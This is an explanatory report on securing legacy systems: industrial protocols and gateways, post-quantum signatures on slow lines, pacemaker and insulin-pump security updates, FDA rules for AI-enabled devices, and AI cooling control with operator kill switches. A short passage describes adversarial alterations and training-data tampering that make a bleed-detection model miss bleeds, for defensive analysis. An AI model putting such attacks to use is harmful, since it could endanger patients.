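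The experiment does show that the choice of method matters a great deal when the limit is this tight. Before either method can start, the controllers also have to agree on keys, which took 373 ms with the lightweight library and 493 ms with TLS. A substation would have to do that in advance, since a relay has no time to negotiate keys during a fault.

### Extra bytes on a slow line

A faster processor does not shorten the time a message spends on a slow line. Many remote sites still use serial lines, which send one bit at a time. At 9,600 baud, such a line carries 9,600 bits a second, and each byte takes 11 bits, eight for the data and three to mark its start and end and help detect errors. An 8-byte message therefore takes 8 × 11 / 9,600 seconds, or about 9 ms. Adding a 16-byte check value makes the message 24 bytes long and triples the time to about 28 ms.

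If a control centre asks 20 pumps in turn for their status over one such line, with an 8-byte question and an 8-byte answer each time, a full round takes about 0.37 seconds, excluding the pauses between messages. Adding a check value to every message increases this to 1.1 seconds. That is fast enough for pumps that fill a reservoir overnight, but too slow for a process that needs a new reading twice a second.

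The owner could shorten the check value to 4 bytes, which would cut each message to about 14 ms but make the value easier to guess. Signing only the questions would cut the round to 0.73 seconds, but the control centre could no longer tell a false answer from a real one.

Methods that require extra messages are even worse on links with long delays. Carlson and colleagues wrote that delays of 300 ms or more are still common in energy systems. If a message takes 300 ms to cross the link, the challenge and reply in DNP3 Secure Authentication add at least 0.6 seconds to a command.

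### Replacing a device or putting a gateway in front

An owner whose equipment cannot sign messages can replace it or put a gateway in front of it. Replacement allows end-to-end protection between devices, but it is expensive, may stop production, and in some plants requires technicians to enter hazardous areas. In Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026), Richard Groome, a specialist at e2e-assure, said that hardware, vendors or the limits of a safety certificate sometimes rule out a retrofit. He recommended closer monitoring in those cases. His employer sells monitoring, but safety certificates are a real difficulty because new software can force an owner to certify a machine again.

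A gateway requires no changes to the old machine. Sain and colleagues built one for a test factory in Salzburg that simulated the production of plastic parts. The old devices were a controller with an unprotected connection and a small computer that simulated a cooling system and used Modbus. The gateway regularly read their values, stored them, and made them available to the rest of the factory through OPC UA, with a separate secure address for each device. Other computers had to log in to the gateway and could not reach the old devices directly.

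The researchers summarised the delay as below 2.6 ms, but their 14,287 measurements ranged from 2.6 to 24.7 ms. They argued that the gateway itself was faster than their test program could measure, which may be true. But if a process has a 3 ms limit, even the slowest message must meet it, and these measurements do not show that it would.

In normal use, most of the delay comes from waiting for the next poll. If the gateway and the control room each poll for new values every 100 ms, and each trip takes 2 ms, a reading can be up to 204 ms old when it reaches the operator. Without the gateway, the maximum would be 102 ms, a difference that operators watching a temperature will not notice.

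The section of the network behind the gateway stays as open as before. Sain and colleagues demonstrated this with an attacker inside that section who changed the cooling system's readings before they reached the gateway. The gateway passed them on over its secure connection, and the operators saw a safe, steady temperature while the machine overheated. In one respect the gateway makes such an attack worse, because operators have more reason to believe a reading that arrives over an authenticated connection.

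The gateway is also read-only. That suits a plant that only needs to monitor an old machine remotely, and it prevents anyone from using the gateway to send the machine commands like those in Lviv. A heating company that has to adjust its boilers remotely would need a gateway that passes on commands, which the researchers left for later work. An intruder who controlled such a gateway could command every machine behind it.

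Wagner and colleagues pointed out that even a device meant only to detect intruders can alter messages if it decrypts and re-encrypts them in transit. In their example, an attacker who takes over such a device could make a robot arm move unexpectedly.

Carlson and colleagues nevertheless favoured gateways, which they called mediators. They wanted the frequently updated cryptography of office networks to end at the mediator, with simple, stable equipment behind it in a physically protected area. This suits a substation with locked doors and few connections. It is less convincing for a large factory, where contractors come and go and anyone near a network socket may be able to reach the old machines. A gateway gives the most protection when only a short cable connects it to the old device.

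Few engineers have studied these weaknesses. Sain and colleagues reviewed 22 publications on gateways and similar ways of connecting old industrial equipment, and only three focused on security.

### Why encryption spread on the web

An industrial system can remain insecure even when it uses a secure protocol. *Missed Opportunities* (Dahlmanns, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2022) examined industrial systems reachable over the public Internet and found that 42 per cent of those using TLS had security deficits, such as missing access control. Without access control, a system can encrypt its traffic perfectly and still let a stranger in. The figure is weak evidence about plants with no Internet connection, which the researchers could not see, but it suggests that many owners find TLS hard to set up properly.

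Websites had the same difficulty and largely overcame it. For years, many site owners left their pages unencrypted because certificates cost money and had to be installed and renewed by hand. In late 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates that a program on the web server could obtain and renew automatically. Let's Encrypt reported that the share of page loads using encryption rose from 58 per cent in June 2017 to 81 per cent in February 2020. Google's Chrome browser added pressure in July 2018, when it began labelling all unencrypted pages "Not secure".

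The web's retrofit covered an enormous installed base, which shows that protection added late can succeed. But the web had several advantages that most plants lack.

Most importantly, nearly every browser already supported TLS, so a site owner who turned on encryption protected visitors without waiting for anyone else. But most old controllers cannot check signatures, so a plant has to change both ends of every connection, as with the reservoir sensor and its display.

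Web browsers also update themselves every few weeks, so their makers can retire a weak method within a year or two. Carlson and colleagues wrote that many owners of grid equipment do not plan to touch a device until it is 12 years old. A certificate from Let's Encrypt has traditionally lasted 90 days, so it would need about 48 renewals before a technician's first visit. The renewals would have to be automatic, but many plants deliberately keep their controllers off the Internet, where they cannot reach the certificate authority. A plant can run its own authority on its internal network, but this takes expertise that the owners in CISA's study mostly had to hire from outside.

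Failure also does less harm on the web. When a site's certificate expires, visitors see a warning and come back later, but a boiler's control system cannot go days without a pressure reading. Web pages also don't have to arrive within 3 ms, and their visitors seldom use a 9,600-baud line.

Finally, a few browser makers could push millions of site owners in the same direction. No company has that much influence in industry, although large buyers could exert some of it. Joint government guidance from January 2025, published by IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, urged plant owners to choose products that are secure on delivery, include all security features in every version and depend as little as possible on the vendor. If enough buyers insisted on this, makers would find it harder to charge a licence fee for turning on signatures. However, this would not help controllers already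 installed, which may stay in use for another ten or twenty years.

### Post-quantum cryptography and equipment that lasts decades

Plants that do add signing may soon have to change how they do it. Many computer networks are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers that could break the public-key methods now in common use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged that the most sensitive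 US networks "immediately accelerate" their switch, according to The Record, a security news site.

A software company can set itself such a deadline because it can update its own servers. A relay that a utility installed in 2024 may not get its first planned visit until 2036.

The new algorithms mainly replace public-key methods, which devices use to prove their identity, agree on keys and check new firmware. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) explains that secure communication often depends on these methods even when a shared key protects most of the data. A TLS connection between two controllers would therefore need changing, but an old DNP3 link whose shared key a technician loaded by hand probably would not. Being certain is hard while the affected algorithms remain secret.

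Signature size is a serious problem on slow lines. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum signing standard, is 2,420 bytes, while a common elliptic-curve signature is 64. An 8-byte message would take the following times to send on the 9,600-baud line.

| Protection added to the message | Total bytes | Time on the line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 ms |
| Check value made with a shared key | 24 | 28 ms |
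| Elliptic-curve signature | 72 | 83 ms |
| ML-DSA signature | 2,428 | 2.8 seconds |

A plant could not put an ML-DSA signature on every message over such a line. It could occasionally use a post-quantum method to agree on a shared key, then use that key to protect each message with a 16-byte check value. The smallest version of ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on keys, requires the two devices to exchange 1,568 bytes. This takes about 1.8 seconds, which would be acceptable once a month at a quiet moment.

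The devices also need enough memory and processing power. Carlson and colleagues described how key lengths grew for RSA, an older public-key method. Experts considered keys of 1,024 or even 768 bits secure before the 2000s, later required 2,048, and then planned for 3,072. Hardware from the late 1990s could hardly have handled the longer keys, and a device that can no longer run current methods stays vulnerable until its owner replaces it.

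CISA wants manufacturers to build equipment whose algorithms an owner can change without buying new hardware, because the move to post-quantum methods will probably come within the working life of products now on sale. Buyers would therefore pay now for memory and speed that the device does not yet need, and get the manufacturer to promise updates for as long as the device will run. They should first check how the device verifies new firmware. If it relies on a public-key method that someone later breaks, an attacker could forge an update, and the owner could no longer safely use updates to fix the problem.

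Gateways are the obvious place to start securing equipment already in service. A plant can replace a gateway every few years and use post-quantum methods on the links that leave the site, without changing the machines behind it. Carlson and colleagues' case for mediators is most persuasive here, because mediators keep the fastest-aging parts out of the equipment with the longest service life.

Some owners may put off signing control messages until post-quantum products are cheap and common. Waiting would make sense for a plant about to buy thousands of devices with fixed algorithms, but less sense for one that can already turn on signing in its existing equipment. An attacker can record encrypted passwords now and read them once the encryption is broken, but breaking signatures later would not let the attacker send false commands retroactively. Until someone can break current signatures in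 practice, they will stop false commands that an unprotected Modbus controller would execute today.

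## Pacemakers, insulin pumps and AI-enabled medical devices

Some medical devices accept radio commands without properly checking who sent them, much as an old controller accepts commands from any computer on its network. Updating an implant's software is harder than updating a controller's, because the implant may be keeping a patient alive during the update. In 2017 Abbott offered an update for about 465,000 pacemakers implanted in American patients, but most of those patients had not received it by 2020. Medtronic could not update some of its older insulin pumps, so in 2019 it offered to replace them.

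### The pacemaker update

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that would otherwise beat too slowly. The Abbott models came from St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought. They also contain a radio that sends readings to a unit in the patient's home, which passes them to a clinic. The cardiologist Leslie Saxon wrote in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* that studies have linked such monitoring to fewer hospital stays and deaths.

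In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment fund that stood to gain if St. Jude's shares fell, published claims that outsiders could tamper with the company's implants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later confirmed a vulnerability that could let someone near the patient change how the pacemaker worked or run down its battery. CISA judged in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) that an attack would take a high level of skill.

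Abbott's update added the missing check by requiring any device that tries to communicate with the pacemaker to provide authorisation first, according to the FDA notice reprinted in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode, pacing at 67 beats a minute, then returned to its earlier settings.

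FDA also published how often St. Jude's previous updates had gone wrong. The last column below applies those rates to all 465,000 pacemakers.

| What goes wrong | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The update does not finish and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| The pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| The pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

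HIPAA Journal reported in 2018 that 0.62 per cent of the pacemaker updates were incomplete, nearly four times the expected rate, although technical staff quickly resolved them.

The forecast for the worst failures was about right. In *Rates of Adoption and Outcomes after Firmware Updates*, Saxon, Varma and colleagues (2020) reported that doctors had to replace 9 of 220,500 pacemakers, or 0.004 per cent, because the update left them permanently in backup mode. The earlier rate of 0.003 per cent would have meant six or seven such cases, so the difference could easily be chance. The two rates also measure slightly different failures, because a pacemaker in backup mode still paces the heart.

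### Why most patients went without it

Abbott had already repaired the home units in January 2017 with a remote software update. Within two months the update had reached about 300,000 units, covering more than 80 per cent of the patients whom clinics were actively monitoring. The pacemaker update reached a much smaller share of patients. About a year after its release, Saxon put the share at roughly 25 per cent of those who had visited a clinic since the announcement. Saxon, Varma and colleagues later found that 24 per cent of Abbott's active heart implants had the new firmware, including defibrillators, for which a similar update was released in 2018.

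The need to travel explains little of the low uptake, because the patients in Saxon's figure were already at the clinic. FDA had told doctors to discuss the update at the next regular visit and decide case by case, and many evidently decided against it. Patients who depended on their pacemaker for every heartbeat were less likely to get the update than others. Saxon, Varma and colleagues thought delaying the update was justifiable because nobody had reported an attack on any of the devices. Saxon chaired Abbott's medical advisory board on cybersecurity, which would if anything have been a reason to defend the update.

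A low installation rate can still be a reasonable result when the alternative is surgery. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* presents the Abbott updates as a success because they spared patients the removal of a working implant. The FDA and Abbott had both advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

Remote updates to the pacemakers would probably have reached more people, but a patient whose update failed at home would have had no doctor present. An update channel can also be a weakness. In October 2018, the FDA warned that the machines used to program Medtronic's heart implants did not verify their connection before downloading new software (Menon, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, 2026). Medtronic responded by blocking those machines from its update network.

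### Weighing a failed update against an attack

A patient who installs the update has about a 1 in 24,500 chance of needing a new pacemaker because of it, and this risk is fairly well known. Nobody knows the chance of an attack, but it would have to be roughly that high or higher to justify the update.

Suppose an attack would be exactly as bad as a failed update, the update would prevent it, and the pacemaker has ten years left. The update is then worth having if the risk of attack is above 1 in 24,500 over those ten years, or 1 in 245,000 a year. Across all 465,000 patients, that threshold is about two successful attacks a year. If all the pacemakers had only one year left, it would be about 19 successful attacks in that year.

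An attack could be much worse than a failed update because it might happen at home, with no one there to help. If an attack is ten times as bad, updating a device with ten years of use left is worthwhile even if attackers would otherwise harm only one of the 465,000 patients every five years.

The record so far contains no such attack. Menon reviewed the 18 cybersecurity notices FDA issued about medical devices between June 2013 and January 2025 and found no reported injuries or deaths. Some harm could have gone unnoticed, because doctors do not routinely examine a pacemaker after a death that looks natural. Still, two attacks a year for several years would probably have left some trace.

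Patients also have a reason to wait, because they can still get the update next year if attacks begin, but cannot undo the decision to update if it makes their pacemaker fail. If attacks did begin, however, many patients would want the update at the same time. Updating all 465,000 pacemakers at three minutes each would take 23,250 hours, not counting the checks before and after.

Dependence on a pacemaker is a weaker reason to refuse a security update than it seems. Dependent patients are in more danger if an update fails, but also if someone attacks the device. The FDA advised doctors to consider updating these patients where temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker were at hand. Those precautions make a failed update much less dangerous but don't help with an attack at home. Dependent patients with access to a hospital that had both therefore had more reason than others to accept the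 update, unless the risk of attack was practically zero, in which case nobody had a security reason to accept it.

### When only one of two devices has the update

Patients with an Abbott defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it beats dangerously fast, had a reason to update its firmware that had nothing to do with attackers. *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* (Qian, Channels and colleagues) describes a 56-year-old woman whose defibrillator gave her a painful shock while she was sitting on her couch, and it shocked her again two hours later.

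Her home unit had the new software, but her defibrillator still had the old firmware. When the unit connected and disconnected several times in a short period, the old firmware treated this as a possible attack and switched the defibrillator to backup mode. In that mode, the defibrillator acted on any heart rate above 146 beats a minute. Her normal settings started at 160 and treated only rates above 214 as the most dangerous kind. She had a history of a fast but less dangerous rhythm, and the doctors concluded that the defibrillator had most likely misclassified it as a deadly one. They could not be certain, because the defibrillator stores no heart recordings in backup mode.

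This is one patient, and the doctors inferred the cause. But by Abbott's own figures, about 0.30 per cent of some 83,000 monitored defibrillators, or roughly 250 devices, had switched to backup mode in this way, and none of them had the new firmware. The update itself had forced doctors to replace 8 defibrillators out of 196,800, so a switch to backup mode was about seventy times as common as a replacement. It was also much easier to fix, since a clinic could restore the settings without surgery, but some patients may have received a needless shock first.

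When the new firmware detects a suspicious connection, it turns off the radio until the patient visits a clinic, but it does not change the treatment settings. Qian and colleagues therefore asked all their patients with these implants to come in. Sixty-one did, and none had an adverse reaction. That group is too small to reveal a failure that affects one in 24,500, but the larger count had already revealed it.

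This case resembles the reservoir sensor whose signed readings an old display might not process correctly. Abbott could repair the home units in two months because they were easy to reach, and many repaired units were then communicating with old implants.

Some older defibrillators could not take the firmware. Doctors could turn off the radio in these devices, which would stop an attack but also end remote monitoring. FDA advised against this, according to HIPAA Journal. Given the benefits Saxon described, patients would probably have lost more than they gained.

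### The insulin pumps that Medtronic replaced

The Medtronic pumps are small computers worn outside the body that deliver insulin under the skin. In June 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect to certain MiniMed models and make them deliver too much insulin or none, either of which can be life-threatening. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) lists eleven groups of models, some sold only outside the United States, and states that Medtronic could not update them.

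For several of the later models, the recall covered only pumps with software below a certain version. Medtronic had apparently fixed the weakness in pumps it made later but could not install the new software on those it had already sold.

Medtronic therefore offered patients a different pump. Replacement removes the weakness completely, and it was practical here because few patients were affected and they could change pumps without an operation, although they needed a prescription and had to learn the new controls. The American Hospital Association's *FDA* (2019) put the number of affected patients in the United States at about 4,000, less than 1% of the number of Abbott's pacemakers.

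While they waited, patients were told by FDA to keep the pump within their control, keep its serial number private, watch their blood sugar closely and connect the pump only to other Medtronic products. But Sarah Zhang reported in The Atlantic in April 2019 that people with diabetes were seeking out old Medtronic pumps because the weakness let them add home-made software that adjusted the insulin automatically. The missing check gave these patients interoperability that the manufacturer did not offer, and a more secure pump would have taken away the treatment they preferred.

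### Emergency access

Requiring a key for all access to an implant protects the patient on an ordinary day but may kill them in an emergency. *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (2008), by Daniel Halperin, Thomas Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, describes an unconscious patient who arrives alone at an emergency room, perhaps in a foreign country. The staff need to find out what implant the patient has, read its data and possibly change its settings. On an ordinary day, the same patient would want to decide exactly who can do those things.

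Every way of giving the staff a key to an implant has a drawback. A patient can carry the key on a card or bracelet, but may lose it or leave it at home. Stuart Schechter, a computer scientist at Microsoft, suggested in 2010 that patients could have the key tattooed in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. A tattoo would be hard to lose, but also hard to change if someone copied the key. A master key held by every hospital would work for any patient, but a leak at any one of several thousand hospitals would compromise it. The manufacturer could give out keys by telephone, but the staff may have only minutes, and the company would have to answer calls at any hour for as long as the implant is in use.

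An implant could also give anyone access when it detects an emergency. But this would leave it unprotected when the patient is weakest, and an attacker who could imitate an emergency could get in at any time.

Requiring the programmer, the device that adjusts an implant's settings, to be close to the patient is perhaps the most natural rule. Older programmers worked only through a wand held against the chest, and anyone close enough to use one could already harm the patient in simpler ways. The long-range radio that made home monitoring possible removed this protection.

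Abbott's update authorises the company's programmers and home units. An emergency room with an Abbott programmer can presumably still treat a patient it has never seen, so the update largely avoids the conflict between security and emergency access. However, the pacemaker probably cannot distinguish a doctor from someone with a stolen programmer.

Halperin and colleagues also discussed the implant's battery, which lasts for years and takes surgery to replace. If the implant uses its battery to check every request, an attacker can drain it by sending requests that fail. In a second paper that year, several of the same researchers proposed powering the check with energy from the requester's radio signal, so that the implant would use its own battery only after accepting the request.

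### A guard worn outside the body

Another proposal requires no changes to the implant. In *They Can Hear Your Heartbeats* (2011), Shyamnath Gollakota, Haitham Hassanieh and colleagues designed a small radio device, called a shield, that the patient wears near the implant. Doctors communicate with the shield over an encrypted link, and the shield relays their commands to the implant.

The shield is a kind of gateway, but an industrial gateway can sit at the end of a cable, whereas anyone's radio signal can reach an implant. The shield therefore has to control what others can receive from the implant and send to it. While the implant transmits, the shield transmits random noise. An eavesdropper receives a mixture of the two and cannot decode it, but the shield can subtract the noise it generated. When the shield detects an unauthorised command, it transmits noise over that too, so the implant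 receives a garbled message and discards it.

In an emergency, staff remove the shield and use their ordinary equipment. If the shield's battery runs out, the patient loses the protection but keeps the treatment. This is the right trade-off for a patient who is far more likely to need an ambulance than to encounter an attacker.

The researchers tested the shield with real heart implants outside the body. An eavesdropper got about half the bits wrong, no better than guessing, while the shield received nearly all the messages. A nearby attacker with a much stronger transmitter could sometimes overpower the noise, and the shield could then only sound an alarm.

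A shield would suit the defibrillators that could not take Abbott's firmware, as well as any implant whose maker has gone out of business. But the patient would have to wear and charge it every day for years to guard against a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. The clinic's programmer and the home unit would also have to work with the shield, so the manufacturer would still have to cooperate unless the patient gave up monitoring.

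### What Section 524B requires of manufacturers

Congress added Section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the Internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets this definition broadly. A device with a USB port counts because someone could connect it, even if the manufacturer never intended that.

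A company that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after the sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must show that the way it designs and maintains the device gives reasonable assurance of security. It must also list the device's software components, so that a hospital can check whether a newly discovered flaw in one of them affects the device. It must make updates available on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks.

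The February 2026 guidance did not raise these demands. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes it mainly as aligning with a new rule on quality management. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the guidance's recommendations are not binding, although the law behind them is.

Section 524B largely misses devices already in use because its requirements begin when a company files an application. The manufacturer of an infusion pump that FDA cleared in 2019 did not need to file a new application in 2023 and can generally keep selling the same design. MedTech Dive similarly criticized FDA's first guidance under the law for lacking provisions for older products. An old design can become subject to the law if the manufacturer changes it enough to need a new application, and FDA counts supplements to earlier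 approvals as applications. This gives companies some reason to leave old products unchanged.

FDA has other powers over older devices, and it treated both the Abbott update and the Medtronic replacements as recalls before Section 524B existed. But a recall begins after someone has found a specific danger, while Section 524B is meant to prepare the manufacturer in advance.

Even for new devices, the law requires companies to make updates available but does not require anyone to install them. Most of Abbott's patients did not get the updates for their devices.

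### Who should pay for legacy devices

Hospitals have thousands of older machines that Section 524B does not cover. The FDA commissioned MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to study them. MITRE's *Managing Legacy Medical Device Cybersecurity Risks* (2023) traces much of the problem to a disagreement about how long a device lasts. Manufacturers count the years they will provide updates, while hospitals count however long the machine still helps patients.

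Suppose a scanner costs $1.5 million and takes good images for fifteen years, but its maker supports it for only ten. Over thirty years, a hospital that replaces its scanner whenever support ends buys three, while one that keeps each scanner for its full working life buys two and saves $1.5 million. If isolating an unsupported scanner from the rest of the network costs $20,000 a year, the second hospital spends $200,000 over the ten unsupported years and still saves $1.3 million. Few finance directors would therefore choose to replace scanners when support ends.

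Hospitals also sell machines they no longer want, often to smaller hospitals that are less able to protect them, so a scanner can become more dangerous with each owner. MITRE found that some devices already count as legacy when a hospital buys them.

Several ways of sharing the cost have had little success. Leasing would leave the old machine with the manufacturer, but hospitals told MITRE that it often costs more than buying and gives them less control, and lessors have little incentive to upgrade the hardware. Trade-in payments like those governments have offered for old cars are not yet common either. They may also be too small, because a new machine can require building work, network changes and staff training on top of the purchase price.

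MITRE recommended a pilot project to find out what manufacturers spend on supporting old devices, what hospitals spend on protecting them and what replacement would cost. The results could inform insurance premiums, grants, product prices or the payments hospitals receive for treatment. MITRE did not decide who should pay, and the membership of its working group may help explain this caution. The group included Abbott, Medtronic and Siemens Healthineers as well as several hospital groups, and manufacturers and hospitals are the two sides most likely to pay.

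The price of future devices should probably include the cost of updates. The manufacturer knows best what ten or fifteen years of updates will cost, and a hospital that knows before it buys when support will end can compare offers. MITRE recommended standard agreements that could include support beyond a device's planned life, and FDA wants companies to tell buyers when support will end and how they will transfer the risk afterwards.

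That does little for machines already in use, which were sold without such a promise. A rural hospital may have to choose between an insecure machine and no machine. Making the hospital pay could end a service that patients need, and billing the manufacturer would change the terms of an old sale. Public grants are easier to defend here, since an attack on one hospital can send its patients to others. MITRE also suggested that larger hospitals help smaller ones. This became easier in 2020, when the federal government relaxed two anti-corruption rules to let hospitals donate some security technology and services.

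MITRE proposed research on modular devices, which could reduce costs by letting a hospital replace an outdated computer and keep the rest of the machine. It is hard to prove that the new part has not changed how the machine treats patients, and even harder when the part is an AI model.

### How manufacturers update AI-enabled devices

By the middle of 2025, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries, roughly half of them from before Section 524B took effect. Most are for radiology. A typical product examines brain scans and moves those with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's queue.

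Manufacturers often want to retrain such a model on new scans, but a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. The law that created Section 524B also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

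The FDA's final guidance from December 2024 sets out three parts for a plan to change an AI-enabled device. The first describes each planned change specifically. The second explains how the company will collect data, retrain and test the model, and deliver the new version, including the results the model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan could not turn a program that finds brain bleeds into one that finds tumours.

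The plan for the bleed detector might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that each version finds at least 93 per cent of the bleeds in a test set and raises false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of healthy scans. With only 500 bleeds in the test set, a measured rate of 93 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 91 to 95 per cent, so the company could miss a small decline.

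### When a security fix changes the model

AI-enabled devices have ordinary software weaknesses and others that come from the model. FDA listed several of these model weaknesses in draft guidance in January 2025. For example, an attacker might tamper with the training data or alter an input so that the model produces a wrong output.

An ordinary security weakness is usually simple to fix under the rules. Repairing the login screen of the bleed detector, for example, does not change the model. FDA guidance from 2017 generally requires no new application for a change that only strengthens security and does not otherwise affect the device. The company does not need a change control plan for such a repair.

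Suppose researchers find that small alterations to a scan can make the model miss a bleed. The company could retrain it on altered scans until it detects those bleeds too. But a model trained this way may do worse on normal scans, as Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). The fix then changes the device's medical performance, and the 2017 exception no longer applies.

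Whether retraining against altered images fits the plan depends on what the company wrote before anyone knew of the weakness. A plan that allows retraining only for new types of scanner does not cover it, even if the new version passes every test. A plan could instead list it as a separate kind of change, with its own tests and a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose. FDA wants specific descriptions. A company cannot describe future attacks exactly, but it can describe the kind of training and the results it will accept. Companies would benefit from including such a change from the start.

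The fix could pass the test and still do more harm than good. Suppose it lowers the share of bleeds the model finds from 95 to 93 per cent, which this plan would still permit. In a group of hospitals that sees 500 bleeds a year, the model would then miss ten more. The fix would benefit patients overall only if attackers would otherwise have hidden more than ten bleeds a year. The pacemaker patient also had to weigh a measurable harm against an unknown risk, but here the company decides for everyone at once. Because a radiologist still reads every scan, some of the ten bleeds would be diagnosed late rather than missed, but the same is true of bleeds that an attacker hides.

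The company could also put a filter in front of the model to reject suspicious scans. The model would stay the same, but the filter would sometimes reject a genuine scan, so the plan would also have to cover this change in the device's behavior.

If the fix falls outside the plan, the company generally has to apply again. FDA aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, but Section 524B requires updates for critical weaknesses as soon as possible. During the review, the company can tell hospitals to switch off the automatic sorting and have radiologists read scans in the order they arrive. That is safe as long as the hospital still has enough radiologists to work without the sorting.

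The plan also depends on the manufacturer controlling the model. If the device uses another company's general-purpose model, that company may change or retire the model on its own schedule. A plan that FDA approved for retraining one model would not normally cover replacing it with another.

Hospitals need to know about changes even when FDA does not have to approve them, because radiologists learn where a program tends to fail and a new version may fail elsewhere. FDA's guidance therefore recommends that the labelling state that a device has a change control plan, and that manufacturers explain to users the changes they make under it.

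## AI systems added to industrial plants

Most plants have automatic controllers that hold a temperature, pressure or flow at a target value, called a setpoint. Engineers often add AI above these controllers to recommend or change the setpoints, while the existing controllers hold the process at them. Google did this with the cooling of its data centres and announced in August 2018 that AI was controlling the cooling directly. Oil, gas and nuclear companies have since installed several kinds of AI, and security agencies have published guidance on AI in operational technology (December 2025) and on AI agents (May 2026).

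### Google DeepMind's cooling system

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, developed a system that recommended data centre cooling settings, which operators checked and entered themselves. The operators learned from it, for example that spreading the work over more machines saved energy, but they found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked for similar savings without the manual work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system Google built in response.

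Every five minutes, the cloud-based AI system collects readings from thousands of sensors in the data centre. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards combinations that would break the operators' safety limits or whose effects it cannot predict confidently, then picks the one that should use the least energy. It sends these settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

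The local check still works if the cloud system has a fault or an intruder has taken it over. A request for dangerously warm water would fail the check, although a wasteful but safe setting would pass.

Operators can take Google's cooling system out of AI control at any time, which returns it to the rules that ran it before. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the controls automatically switch to a neutral state. Because the old controls still worked, Google could add the AI without trusting it completely.

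When direct control began, the data centres used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than before. After nine months they used about 30 per cent less, which Gamble and Gao attributed to the growing amount of data. Google had confined the system to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

Google's 2016 claim that AI cut its data centres' cooling energy by up to 40 per cent is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026). The institute cautioned that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can expect. Google reported that in 2025 its data centres used 9 units of energy on cooling, power distribution and other overheads for every 100 units used by the computers. Even if cooling accounted for all 9, cutting it by another 30 per cent would save only about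 2.5 per cent of the data centres' total energy use.

### The trial in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence, from a trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that supplies building controls. The trial ran for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and the ordinary controls ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. Under the AI, cooling used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other building. Engineers had tuned the ordinary controls beforehand, so the AI might save more in an average building.

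The trial used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre system as a confirmed use of this method, although Luo and colleagues described their core algorithm as similar to Google's. Whether Google's system used reinforcement learning matters little for security, because the local limits work the same way however the settings are chosen.

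Connecting the AI to the old equipment took a lot of work. Some sensors had gaps in their records, were stuck on one value or gave physically impossible readings. Others used different units from the limits the AI had to stay within. The building managers also had to turn their experience into explicit limits for the first time, with 59 on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. When contradictory limits left the AI with no permitted setting, the old controls took over. The researchers made a checklist of data problems at the first site, which they used to do the work at the second much more quickly.

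The AI also learned to correct for sensors that disagreed. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F, so the AI set the chiller to 47°F to make the pipe sensor read 45°F. This was correct if the pipe sensor was accurate, but if the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was 2°F too warm. An intruder could presumably cause the same error by falsifying the pipe reading, much as the attacker in the Salzburg test factory hid an overheating machine.

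The AI could take control only after the building's operator turned on a switch. Either DeepMind's team or Trane could turn the AI off, but only Trane could turn it back on. This rule makes sense for any plant that lets an outside company adjust its equipment, because restarting the AI by mistake could do damage, while a mistaken shutoff usually just wastes some energy.

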